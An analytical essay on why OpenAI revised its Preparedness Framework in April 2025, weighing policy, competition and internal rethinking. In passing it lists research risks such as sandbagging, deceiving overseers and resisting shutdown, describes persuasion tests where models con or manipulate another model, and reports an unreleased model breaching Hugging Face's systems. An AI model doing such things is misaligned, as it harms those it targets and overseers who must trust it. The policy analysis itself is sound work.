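# OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework and what caused it

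## The two versions of the framework and three explanations for the change

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what safeguards those models need. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has issued two versions. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023. *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, replaced it on 15 April 2025.

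In version 2, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks, moved nuclear weapons and some kinds of AI autonomy into a category with lighter requirements, reduced four risk levels to two, and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an unsafe system. It also wrote much more about the protections a dangerous model needs. Government policy, competition and OpenAI's own experience could each have produced changes like these, and telling the causes apart requires knowing what the framework does.

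### Why AI developers publish safety frameworks

In 2023, AI had no regulation comparable to that of nuclear technology, which governments regulate heavily because its misuse can be catastrophic. In *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of these policies, the Federation of American Scientists described developers as stepping in where regulation had yet to catch up. It judged that existing models posed no catastrophic danger, but that nobody could confidently predict which capabilities larger ones would have. A safety framework deals with that uncertainty by fixing the response in advance. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it as models improve, and commits to protections that must be in place once the tests find it. The Federation warned that without such commitments, the tendency to put speed before safety might prevail.

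In September 2023, ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, outlined the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", a few days after OpenAI's rival Anthropic released one that ARC Evals had helped write. Several other companies, including DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, published similar documents before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the framework as a guide for spotting advances in capability and planning its response.

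The Federation thought these voluntary policies were worthwhile but saw two weaknesses that bear on what happened in 2025. Precautions cost money, so developers had an incentive to interpret the loosely worded thresholds in their own favor. Developers could also reduce the perceived need for regulation by looking careful. If a developer wrote its framework partly to head off regulation, that motive would weaken once regulation looked less likely.

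### From a test result to a release decision

Under version 2, the process starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous level. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The findings go into a Capabilities Report.

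The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. It weighs the evidence as a whole, so a test score does not automatically decide the outcome. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Safeguards Report describes how the harm could come about, which protections are meant to prevent it and how well they work. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.

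The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which cannot block a decision. The Beta version had the same basic structure. The blogger thezvi objected at the time, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that it had no veto points. He would have required the technical team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board all to approve a risky release, and cited the Challenger space shuttle, where engineers could advise against the launch but could not stop it.

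Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how the process works at Critical, the top risk level. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, and *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Version 2 therefore allows the release of a model rated Critical, but requires stronger protections, starting during development.

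### The Beta version

The Beta version tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and improve AI systems without close human direction. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

In cybersecurity, for example, a low-risk model helped attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A medium-risk model made skilled operators much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. A high-risk model could, among other things, work out attacks on well-defended targets without human help. A critical-risk model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) across all software projects, or plan and carry out novel attacks given only a general goal.

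OpenAI was to record two levels for each category on a scorecard, the risk before protections and the risk after them. It would obtain both by running the same tests on different versions of the model. OpenAI could deploy a model only if every score after protections was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every such score was high or lower. The framework also set standing duties, including monthly reports to the leadership and the board, audits by independent third parties, safety drills, and a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", dangers that the four categories missed.

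OpenAI also called its own thresholds speculative and expected to update them often, so a revision by 2025 is unsurprising, but the specific changes need explaining.

### Version 2

Version 2 divides dangerous capabilities into two classes. Tracked Categories are those OpenAI measures for every release the framework covers, with set levels that trigger safeguards. There are three:

- biological and chemical capabilities
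- cybersecurity
- AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research

Research Categories are areas that OpenAI studies without setting levels for them. There are five:

- Long-range Autonomy: carrying through a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- Sandbagging: performing differently in safety tests than in real use, for instance by hiding ability
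- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- Undermining Safeguards: deceiving overseers or sabotaging the protections around the model
- Nuclear and Radiological: helping someone to build a nuclear or radiological weapon

Two levels remain for the Tracked Categories. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

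OpenAI decides what to track by five criteria, and a risk has to meet all of them:

1. Plausible. Someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. A believable scenario reaches the threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new. Without frontier AI, the same actor could not bring about the harm at the same scale or cost using existing tools, for which OpenAI takes those of 2021 as an example.
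5. Instantaneous or irremediable. The harm is felt at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Unlike the other criteria, "measurable" concerns the state of testing, so a serious danger can be left off the list because nobody yet knows how to test for it. The Research Categories partly address that problem, because OpenAI promises to develop scenarios and tests for them and may add them to the list later. OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category because it judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and it left the subject to other company policies.

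The main changes, side by side:

| Subject | Beta version (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm in scope | Severe harm or death of "many individuals", or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Choice of categories | A minimal set of "tripwires", no formal criteria | Five written criteria |
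| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Tracked, as a category of its own |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Research Category |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | Tracked as one category | Self-improvement tracked; two other parts are Research Categories |
| Sandbagging, undermining safeguards | No categories of their own | Research Categories |
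| Unforeseen risks | Standing search for "unknown unknowns" | General risk assessment and periodic review |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Bar for release | Medium or lower after protections | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Bar for further development | High or lower after protections | At Critical, sufficient safeguards during development |
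| Proof that protections work | Same capability tests, run again on the protected model | Separate assessment of each safeguard |
| Misaligned models (those acting against their developer's intentions) | One requirement, at critical | A separate class of safeguards |
| Main record | Scorecard and monthly report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before each covered release; during development if forecasts justify it |
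| Outside checks | Independent audits, at intervals set by the advisory group | Third-party testing where OpenAI finds it warranted and feasible |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | Deprioritized |
| Rivals' unsafe releases | No provision | Possible adjustment of safeguards, under conditions (the rival-release clause) |
| Board | Board oversees and can reverse decisions | Board committee oversees; board can reverse decisions |

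### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI opened version 2 with four reasons for the update. The most important was that it now expected models that could cause severe harm without safeguards. Until then, OpenAI had considered its models safe to release in the tracked areas because they were too weak to cause such harm, even without safeguards. Now it would have to design safeguards it could rely on, which takes more planning than measuring capabilities does.

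OpenAI's next reason was that it was releasing models more often. Advances in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, allowed it to improve models with less training than before. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests measured the right things.

OpenAI also pointed to the growing number of companies building frontier models as a reason to share its latest thinking and contribute to common safety work. Finally, it cited what it had learned from a year of research on safety frameworks, consultations with outsiders, and other developers' updated frameworks. In footnotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the pairing of Capabilities Reports with Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's policy and that the five criteria draw in part on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The accompanying announcement,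 *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also cited lessons from testing, outside experts and the field.

None of the four reasons mentions a change in government policy. Two refer to competition but don't describe it as a pressure on OpenAI. A company has little to gain from announcing that it relaxed a safety rule to keep up with a rival or because officials had stopped asking for it, so these omissions are weak evidence about what caused the change.

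### Three explanations and how to test them

The government retreat explanation is that public authorities, especially the US federal government, lost interest in certain risks or precautions, and OpenAI dropped what nobody was demanding any more. The rivalry explanation is that OpenAI loosened rules that slowed its releases or put it at a disadvantage against developers with weaker ones. The internal rethinking explanation is that people at OpenAI found parts of the Beta version badly designed or wrongly aimed and fixed them, drawing partly on other companies' frameworks.

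The Beta version required any team proposing a change to the framework to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. Such a summary should therefore exist for version 2, and it could settle much of the question of why the framework changed. OpenAI published a change log of twelve items with version 2 but not the summary, and no internal record of the decision appears to be public, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

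Timing is the most obvious evidence for choosing among the three explanations, but probably the least decisive. If government retreat caused the change, each loosened rule should follow a visible shift in official policy on the risk concerned. If rivalry caused it, the change should follow a competitor's advance. If rethinking caused it, the change should follow tests that exposed a fault or another developer's publication of a better design. The events of early 2025 include possible triggers for more than one of these explanations.

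Stated reasons are more useful as evidence when they are specific, since people who have found a fault can usually name it. The change log gives specific reasons on several points. OpenAI called the old practice of re-running capability tests on the protected model "flawed", and removed the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in the work. If rivalry caused the revision, one would expect the document to mention release speed and other laboratories, and it does so to some extent. If government retreat was the cause, it would more likely show in what the document leaves out. OpenAI described the Beta version as a way of meeting voluntary safety commitments it had made in July 2023, and version 2 does not mention them. But they could also be missing because OpenAI simply shortened its introduction, so I would not put much weight on the omission.

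Stated reasons help when they are specific, since people who have found a fault can usually name it.

 An omission names nothing.

The direction of change distinguishes the explanations better. Government retreat and rivalry should both loosen rules. Retreat should loosen those on subjects that officials have dropped, even if they barely burdened OpenAI, while rivalry should loosen those that delay a release, whatever their subject. Rethinking could loosen or tighten rules, and version 2 includes some tightening. The Critical level in cybersecurity used to require zero-day attacks across all software projects and now requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a less capable model reaches it. thezvi had asked for nearly that change in his comments on the Beta version.

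However, more detail does not always make a commitment firmer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify what level of assurance the safeguards must reach. It is useful to compare the versions rule by rule, looking for what OpenAI could do after April 2025 that it could not do before.

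Other developers are a natural comparison group. If the federal government's retreat was the cause, several American companies should have dropped similar commitments at about the same time. Competition also affects the whole market, but it should most affect companies that are releasing quickly or losing ground. If each company was learning from its own tests, the changes should vary more from company to company. Companies may also copy one another, which would make their policies more alike without any outside pressure. The order of publication and any shared wording can help distinguish copying from a common cause.

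The remaining way to test the explanations is to see what OpenAI does when the pressure reverses. If it dropped commitments because governments lost interest, it should restore them when laws require them. If it dropped them because of rivals, it should restore them when rivals tighten their own rules or competition eases. If it made changes because its thinking changed, it should keep them in both cases and reverse them only in response to new evidence about the models.

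In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The document lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed a year earlier. This early evidence is roughly what we would expect if government retreat explains the change, although the subject came back in a compliance document while OpenAI continued to call the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

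In August, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests of Astra pointed to the Critical level, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the new training safeguards as work in progress. This time, the pressure to tighten the rules came from an accident and the models' growing abilities, which supports the view that OpenAI revises its rules in response to evidence. However, it cannot show that evidence also led OpenAI to relax rules in 2025.

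The three explanations can also combine. Competition might make a slow test seem not worth the delay, which gives people a reason to look for its technical faults, and an indifferent government makes dropping it less risky. The combination may differ for persuasion, safety drills and the rival-release clause, so each change should be examined separately.

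## What was happening around OpenAI before April 2025

Most of the outside events that could explain version 2 of the framework happened in the three months before OpenAI published it. President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, R1, that month. The changes inside OpenAI began earlier, by July 2024 at the latest.

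### What the federal government required, and when it stopped

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven weeks before OpenAI published the Beta version. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

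Those companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Pending federal guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any that the company had run on four subjects:

- making biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use
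- finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them
- using software or tools to "influence real or virtual events"
- self-replication

This list only partly matches the Beta version's categories. Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in both, and self-replication was one part of what OpenAI called model autonomy. The phrase about influencing events could cover propaganda, but it could equally describe a model that operates other software or machines, so it is doubtful evidence that the US government ever asked for persuasion tests. The reporting rules also didn't set a level of danger at which a developer had to hold a model back.

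Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 Biden-era actions that he canceled together, and gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation ended OpenAI's duty to report test results on all four subjects. Since OpenAI kept tracking biology and cybersecurity, the revocation alone can't explain which categories the company dropped.

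Trump issued a second order, specifically about AI, on 23 January. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that policy. He also gave them 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

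Vice President JD Vance told other governments at the Paris AI summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Spectator quoted him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 nations, including China, had endorsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

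Vance's speech at the Paris AI Summit was less sweeping than its best-known line. In *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), he promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and allowed near the end that not every safety concern should be thrown out. His sharpest complaints were about restrictions on speech. He objected to European rules against misinformation and pledged that American AI systems would never restrict free expression. Of the areas where OpenAI later loosened its rules, persuasion is the closest to what Vance attacked. A company that tests its models for political influence might have worried about appearing to police opinion, though nothing public shows that OpenAI reasoned this way.

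### State bills and European drafts

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI made a submission to the White House office drafting the Action Plan. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, opened the submission by citing Trump's order and Vance's speech. OpenAI (2025) asked for a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department, possibly through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about risks and capabilities and, according to Insurance Journal (2025), offer voluntary access to their models. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models.

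A month before revising its own safety policy, OpenAI was asking the federal government to shield it from state laws on the same subject. It counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year and acknowledged that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. The only example it named was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

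Fortune (2025) saw the request for federal law to override state laws as a reversal, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for AI regulation many times. Google made the same request, as TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reported, in a consultation that drew more than 8,700 submissions. OpenAI still wanted the government to be involved in addressing dangerous capabilities. It asked for federal technical standards for testing frontier models, and for classified threat intelligence to help companies deal with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

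The state bills complicate the explanation that OpenAI revised its framework because the government had retreated. Federal pressure on OpenAI fell in early 2025, but states had proposed so many bills that the company made their number the first item in its submission. It therefore still had a motive to head off regulation by looking careful.

The EU's AI Act had taken effect in August 2024 and duties for general-purpose models were on their way, but the president of the European Commission promised in Paris to cut red tape. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman, who was also there, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Negotiators were still drafting the code of practice that would show developers how to comply with the Act. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the latest draft had made it voluntary, rather than mandatory,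 to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Some members of the European Parliament objected. By the time OpenAI dropped persuasion, the pressure to test for something closely related was weakening in both Brussels and Washington.

### DeepSeek and the pace of releases

In the March submission, OpenAI played down R1's abilities, rating them "at best on par with several US models", but took the release as a sign of how close the race had become. It wrote that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The submission is the clearest public record of OpenAI's view of its competition in the weeks before version 2. But it is also a lobbying document, and a narrow lead helped OpenAI's case against state regulation, so OpenAI may have somewhat overstated its alarm.

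OpenAI also told the White House that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft. These crimes are far below the framework's threshold of severe harm, but OpenAI was describing a competitor with weaker safeguards a month before it published its clause about rivals' releases. The idea for the clause can't have come from DeepSeek, however, because other developers had written similar ones earlier.

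The number of companies close to the frontier is harder to determine. OpenAI gave no figure in version 2. In March it had said that 16 leading developers had signed a set of international safety commitments, but signing required no particular level of capability, and the group at the very front was probably smaller.

There is better evidence that OpenAI was speeding up. OpenAI mentioned more frequent releases in version 2, and news reports just before the revision said it had markedly shortened its safety tests since GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* relayed those reports along with a reply from Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at OpenAI. He said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

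That answer is consistent with OpenAI having built good automated tests, which let it apply the same scrutiny in less time. It is also consistent with OpenAI having already decided to release faster and adopting automated tests for that reason, whether or not they find as much. The comparison with GPT-4 covers two years, so part of the shortening may well predate both R1 and the Trump administration. OpenAI could therefore have been writing an existing practice into policy when it stated a preference for automated tests in Version 2.

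OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as version 2 but published no safety report for it, saying it was not a frontier model, Goldman and Kahn reported. In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI listed six earlier releases for which it had published preparedness findings (GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5) and promised to do the same "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, so the promise allowed it to exempt GPT-4.1. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the two reporters that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

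Several outsiders went further and named a motive. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, said a race to the bottom was speeding up. None of them cited inside knowledge of how OpenAI wrote version 2. They inferred a motive from the text and the company's record, which may be reasonable but adds no independent evidence.

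### Who was in charge of preparedness

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job focused on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Less than a week later, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with concerns about safety at the company.

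On 23 July, Altman announced that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over the team, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). He described this as "part of unifying our safety work", Verdict reported. A researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, was to manage much of the daily work, according to a source Reuters cited second-hand. Heidecke replaced Weng as head of safety systems later in 2024, and The Next Web lists preparedness evaluations among his responsibilities.

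Candela then left the role as well. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team about three weeks earlier. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* first reported the change. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams, whose work included capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

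In less than a year, the team had lost its founder and his successor, and its work was no longer done in one place. The wider safety staff had also been shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He attributed this to people "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. The count comes from one former employee and includes people outside the Preparedness team.

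The turnover is consistent with more than one explanation of the revision. New leaders often rewrite the policies they inherit, and people who run tests every month will notice which parts of a framework they never use. But a rule is also easier to relax after the people who wrote it have left or changed roles.

### The March 2025 statement

In early March, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break. It had therefore thought it sensible to treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify, as it did in 2019 when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and believed the way to make the next one safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

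If release is mainly a source of danger, a rule that delays it improves safety but costs the company money. If release is also how a company learns what can go wrong, delaying it adds some risk too, and framework rules that hold back moderately risky models become harder to defend. A company that accepted this argument would be expected to loosen its rules roughly as OpenAI did in April. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to release quickly, and the statement isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI came to believe it before or after it became convenient.

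Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of misrepresenting how it had handled GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. If he is right, OpenAI's thinking changed less than the company claimed. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised the document's openness but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

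In the same statement, OpenAI still listed "personalized propaganda" among the ways people could misuse AI, six weeks before it removed persuasion from the framework. It also described revision as "a built-in principle" of the framework, meant to avoid keeping safety methods that were no longer useful.

### When the revision began

OpenAI has not said when it started work on version 2. The best clue is that the spokesperson who talked to Obsolete also said Candela had been closely involved in preparing it. Candela took over the team in July 2024 and left around March 2025, so at least some of the drafting happened in that period. It probably began before Trump took office.

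Parts of the text are certainly later. In the passage on persuasion, OpenAI links to an edition of its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave) dated 12 February 2025, the day after Vance's speech, and to a report on misuse from the same month. OpenAI also describes Meta's framework, which influenced its five criteria, as "recent", so it was still working on the criteria, or at least their wording, in early 2025. Persuasion was also still affecting releases in February, when OpenAI withheld the model behind its deep research tool from outside developers while it studied persuasion risks.

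OpenAI probably began the revision before federal policy changed, but it may have made some of its most disputed choices afterwards. Politics could have influenced even a draft from late 2024, because anyone could have expected a change of policy once Trump won the election that November.

### How the dates fit the three explanations

| Date | Event | What it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Mądry leaves the Preparedness team; Candela and Weng take over | Internal rethinking; too early for the federal retreat |
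| 20–23 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and starts work on an Action Plan | Government retreat, though not the choice of categories |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Rivalry |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris | Government retreat, most closely on persuasion |
| Early March 2025 | OpenAI publishes its statement on safety and alignment | Internal rethinking; also compatible with rivalry |
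| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI asks for protection from state laws and warns of a narrowing lead | Government retreat and rivalry |
| Around March 2025 | Candela leaves the preparedness role | No explanation in particular |
| By mid-April 2025 | The draft EU code makes disinformation testing voluntary | Government retreat, on persuasion only |
| April 2025 | Reports appear of shorter safety testing | Rivalry, or rethinking if automated tests replaced slower ones |
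| Mid-April 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a safety report | Rivalry, or a narrow reading of "frontier" |

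## Persuasion stops being a tracked risk

Persuasion is the only one of the Beta version's four risk categories that OpenAI removed from the framework entirely. The timing in early 2025 makes a political motive plausible, since Vance's sharpest complaints in Paris concerned restrictions on speech. But OpenAI's own safety reports from the months before version 2 show that it was already unhappy with how it measured persuasion. That dissatisfaction better explains why it dropped the old tests than why it dropped the whole category.

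### The four levels

In the Beta version, OpenAI defined persuasion as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs, or act on them, through fixed content or conversation. It graded models by the quality of human persuasion they could mass-produce. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model that can match that quality makes strong persuasion possible with almost no effort.

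| Level | What the model can produce | What OpenAI expected to follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Content as persuasive as a low-quality article | Almost nothing, since such articles are already everywhere |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a random person | Significant help for biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns, scams and targeted phishing |
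| High | Content as effective as a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent was, or how to tell when a model had become as effective as one.

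The Beta version of the framework treated persuasion as a serious risk. It ended with two examples of how the rules would apply, the first about a newly trained model rated High on persuasion. In that example, OpenAI tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups cannot steal the model, and plans protections to reduce the risk to Medium. It releases the model only after its leadership approves the plan and an outside audit confirms the lower rating. OpenAI did not say what the protections would be. Altman had recently predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

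### What OpenAI planned to test, and what it tested

A sample scorecard in the Beta version outlined tests of what people believe or do after interacting with a model. Some would measure how much the model changed people's political beliefs compared with human writers, or with a human friend over a long series of conversations. Others would count donations to charity, installations of a browser extension, or employees who gave their login details to a phishing site. OpenAI also suggested testing whether a model could get a biology laboratory to approve subtly dangerous proposals, or persuade employees to copy the model's weights. It labeled the scorecard illustrative, so it was not committing to run these tests.

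OpenAI later published narrower tests in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. The *o1 System Card* (2024), dated 5 December, describes four tests for the reasoning model o1.

The ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum with 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive human replies, and had models write their own replies. Human evaluators graded the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 grades. A model's percentile is the probability that evaluators rate a random reply from the model above a random human one. GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and the smaller o1-mini all scored between roughly the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th.

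In another test, models wrote short political messages like those people post on social media. Their prompts called for strategies such as sarcasm, disparagement or logical argument. Human subjects compared two messages by different models, arguing for the same side, and picked the more persuasive. The version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT beat all the o1 models in the results. A version of o1 without safety training came close, winning 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI left out the finished o1 because it refused to write the messages.

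The remaining two tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays a mark who has just received $100. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations and recorded how often the mark paid and how much of the money the con artist got. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. GPT-4o is then told about the game and tries to guess the codeword, and the tested model wins only if the guess is wrong.

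OpenAI reran some of these tests in February 2025 on deep research, a tool that does long research tasks online, and on GPT-4.5, its largest language model at the time. The scores come from the o1 card, the *Deep Research System Card* and the *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

| Test | o1 | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChangeMyView | About 80th–90th percentile | About 80th–90th percentile | Not listed |
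| Political messages, wins against GPT-4o | 47.1%, without safety training | Not listed | Not listed |
| MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | 27% | 36% | 57% |
| MakeMePay, share of the money obtained | 4% | 21% | Below 21% |
| MakeMeSay, games won | Roughly 20% above GPT-4o | 24%, below GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI's rating | Medium | Medium | Medium |

OpenAI noticed that GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only two or three dollars, which partly explains why it succeeded so often at getting payments. It raised less in total than deep research did because the payments were small.

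These tests are poor measures of the danger OpenAI described in 2023. None of them measured whether a person changed a belief or did anything as a result. In the two games, the model only had to persuade another AI model, GPT-4o, which may be easier or harder to fool than a human. In ChangeMyView, the evaluators graded the arguments, which doesn't show whether the arguments persuaded them.

The results were also hard to interpret. ChangeMyView no longer distinguished between the models, since GPT-4o, o1 and deep research all scored in the same band. The two games ranked the models differently. Deep research obtained more money than any other model in MakeMePay, but did worse than the older GPT-4o at MakeMeSay. In December OpenAI had observed that success at MakeMeSay seemed to correlate with intelligence. GPT-4.5 then scored 72% on that test, although OpenAI did not consider it a frontier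 model and it trailed o1 and deep research on most of the other tests of dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI also published no rule for turning a score into a rating. The Medium level describes a model that persuades about as well as typical human writing. Models that beat 80 to 90% of persuasive human replies are already well past that, yet OpenAI kept the rating at Medium because o1 did not outperform top human writers. There is a wide gap between a top writer on a Reddit forum and a national change agent, and the Safety Advisory Group had to place models within it mostly by judgment.

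Testing also shrank in those three months. The o1 card lists four persuasion tests, the deep research card three and the GPT-4.5 card two. The two that remained were automated games, and both tests with human judges were gone. The cuts fit the rethinking explanation, because a test on which every model gets the same score is of little use. They also fit the rivalry explanation, because recruiting human judges takes time and OpenAI was releasing models faster. The cards don't give a reason for the cuts.

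### The rethink of February 2025

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, was the first clear public sign that OpenAI might stop tracking persuasion. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because the real-world risk depends on how someone personalizes content, distributes it at scale and presents it over time, as well as on the ability to write persuasive text. It pointed to influence operations it had caught on its own platform, which often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. It said much the same in the GPT-4.5 card.

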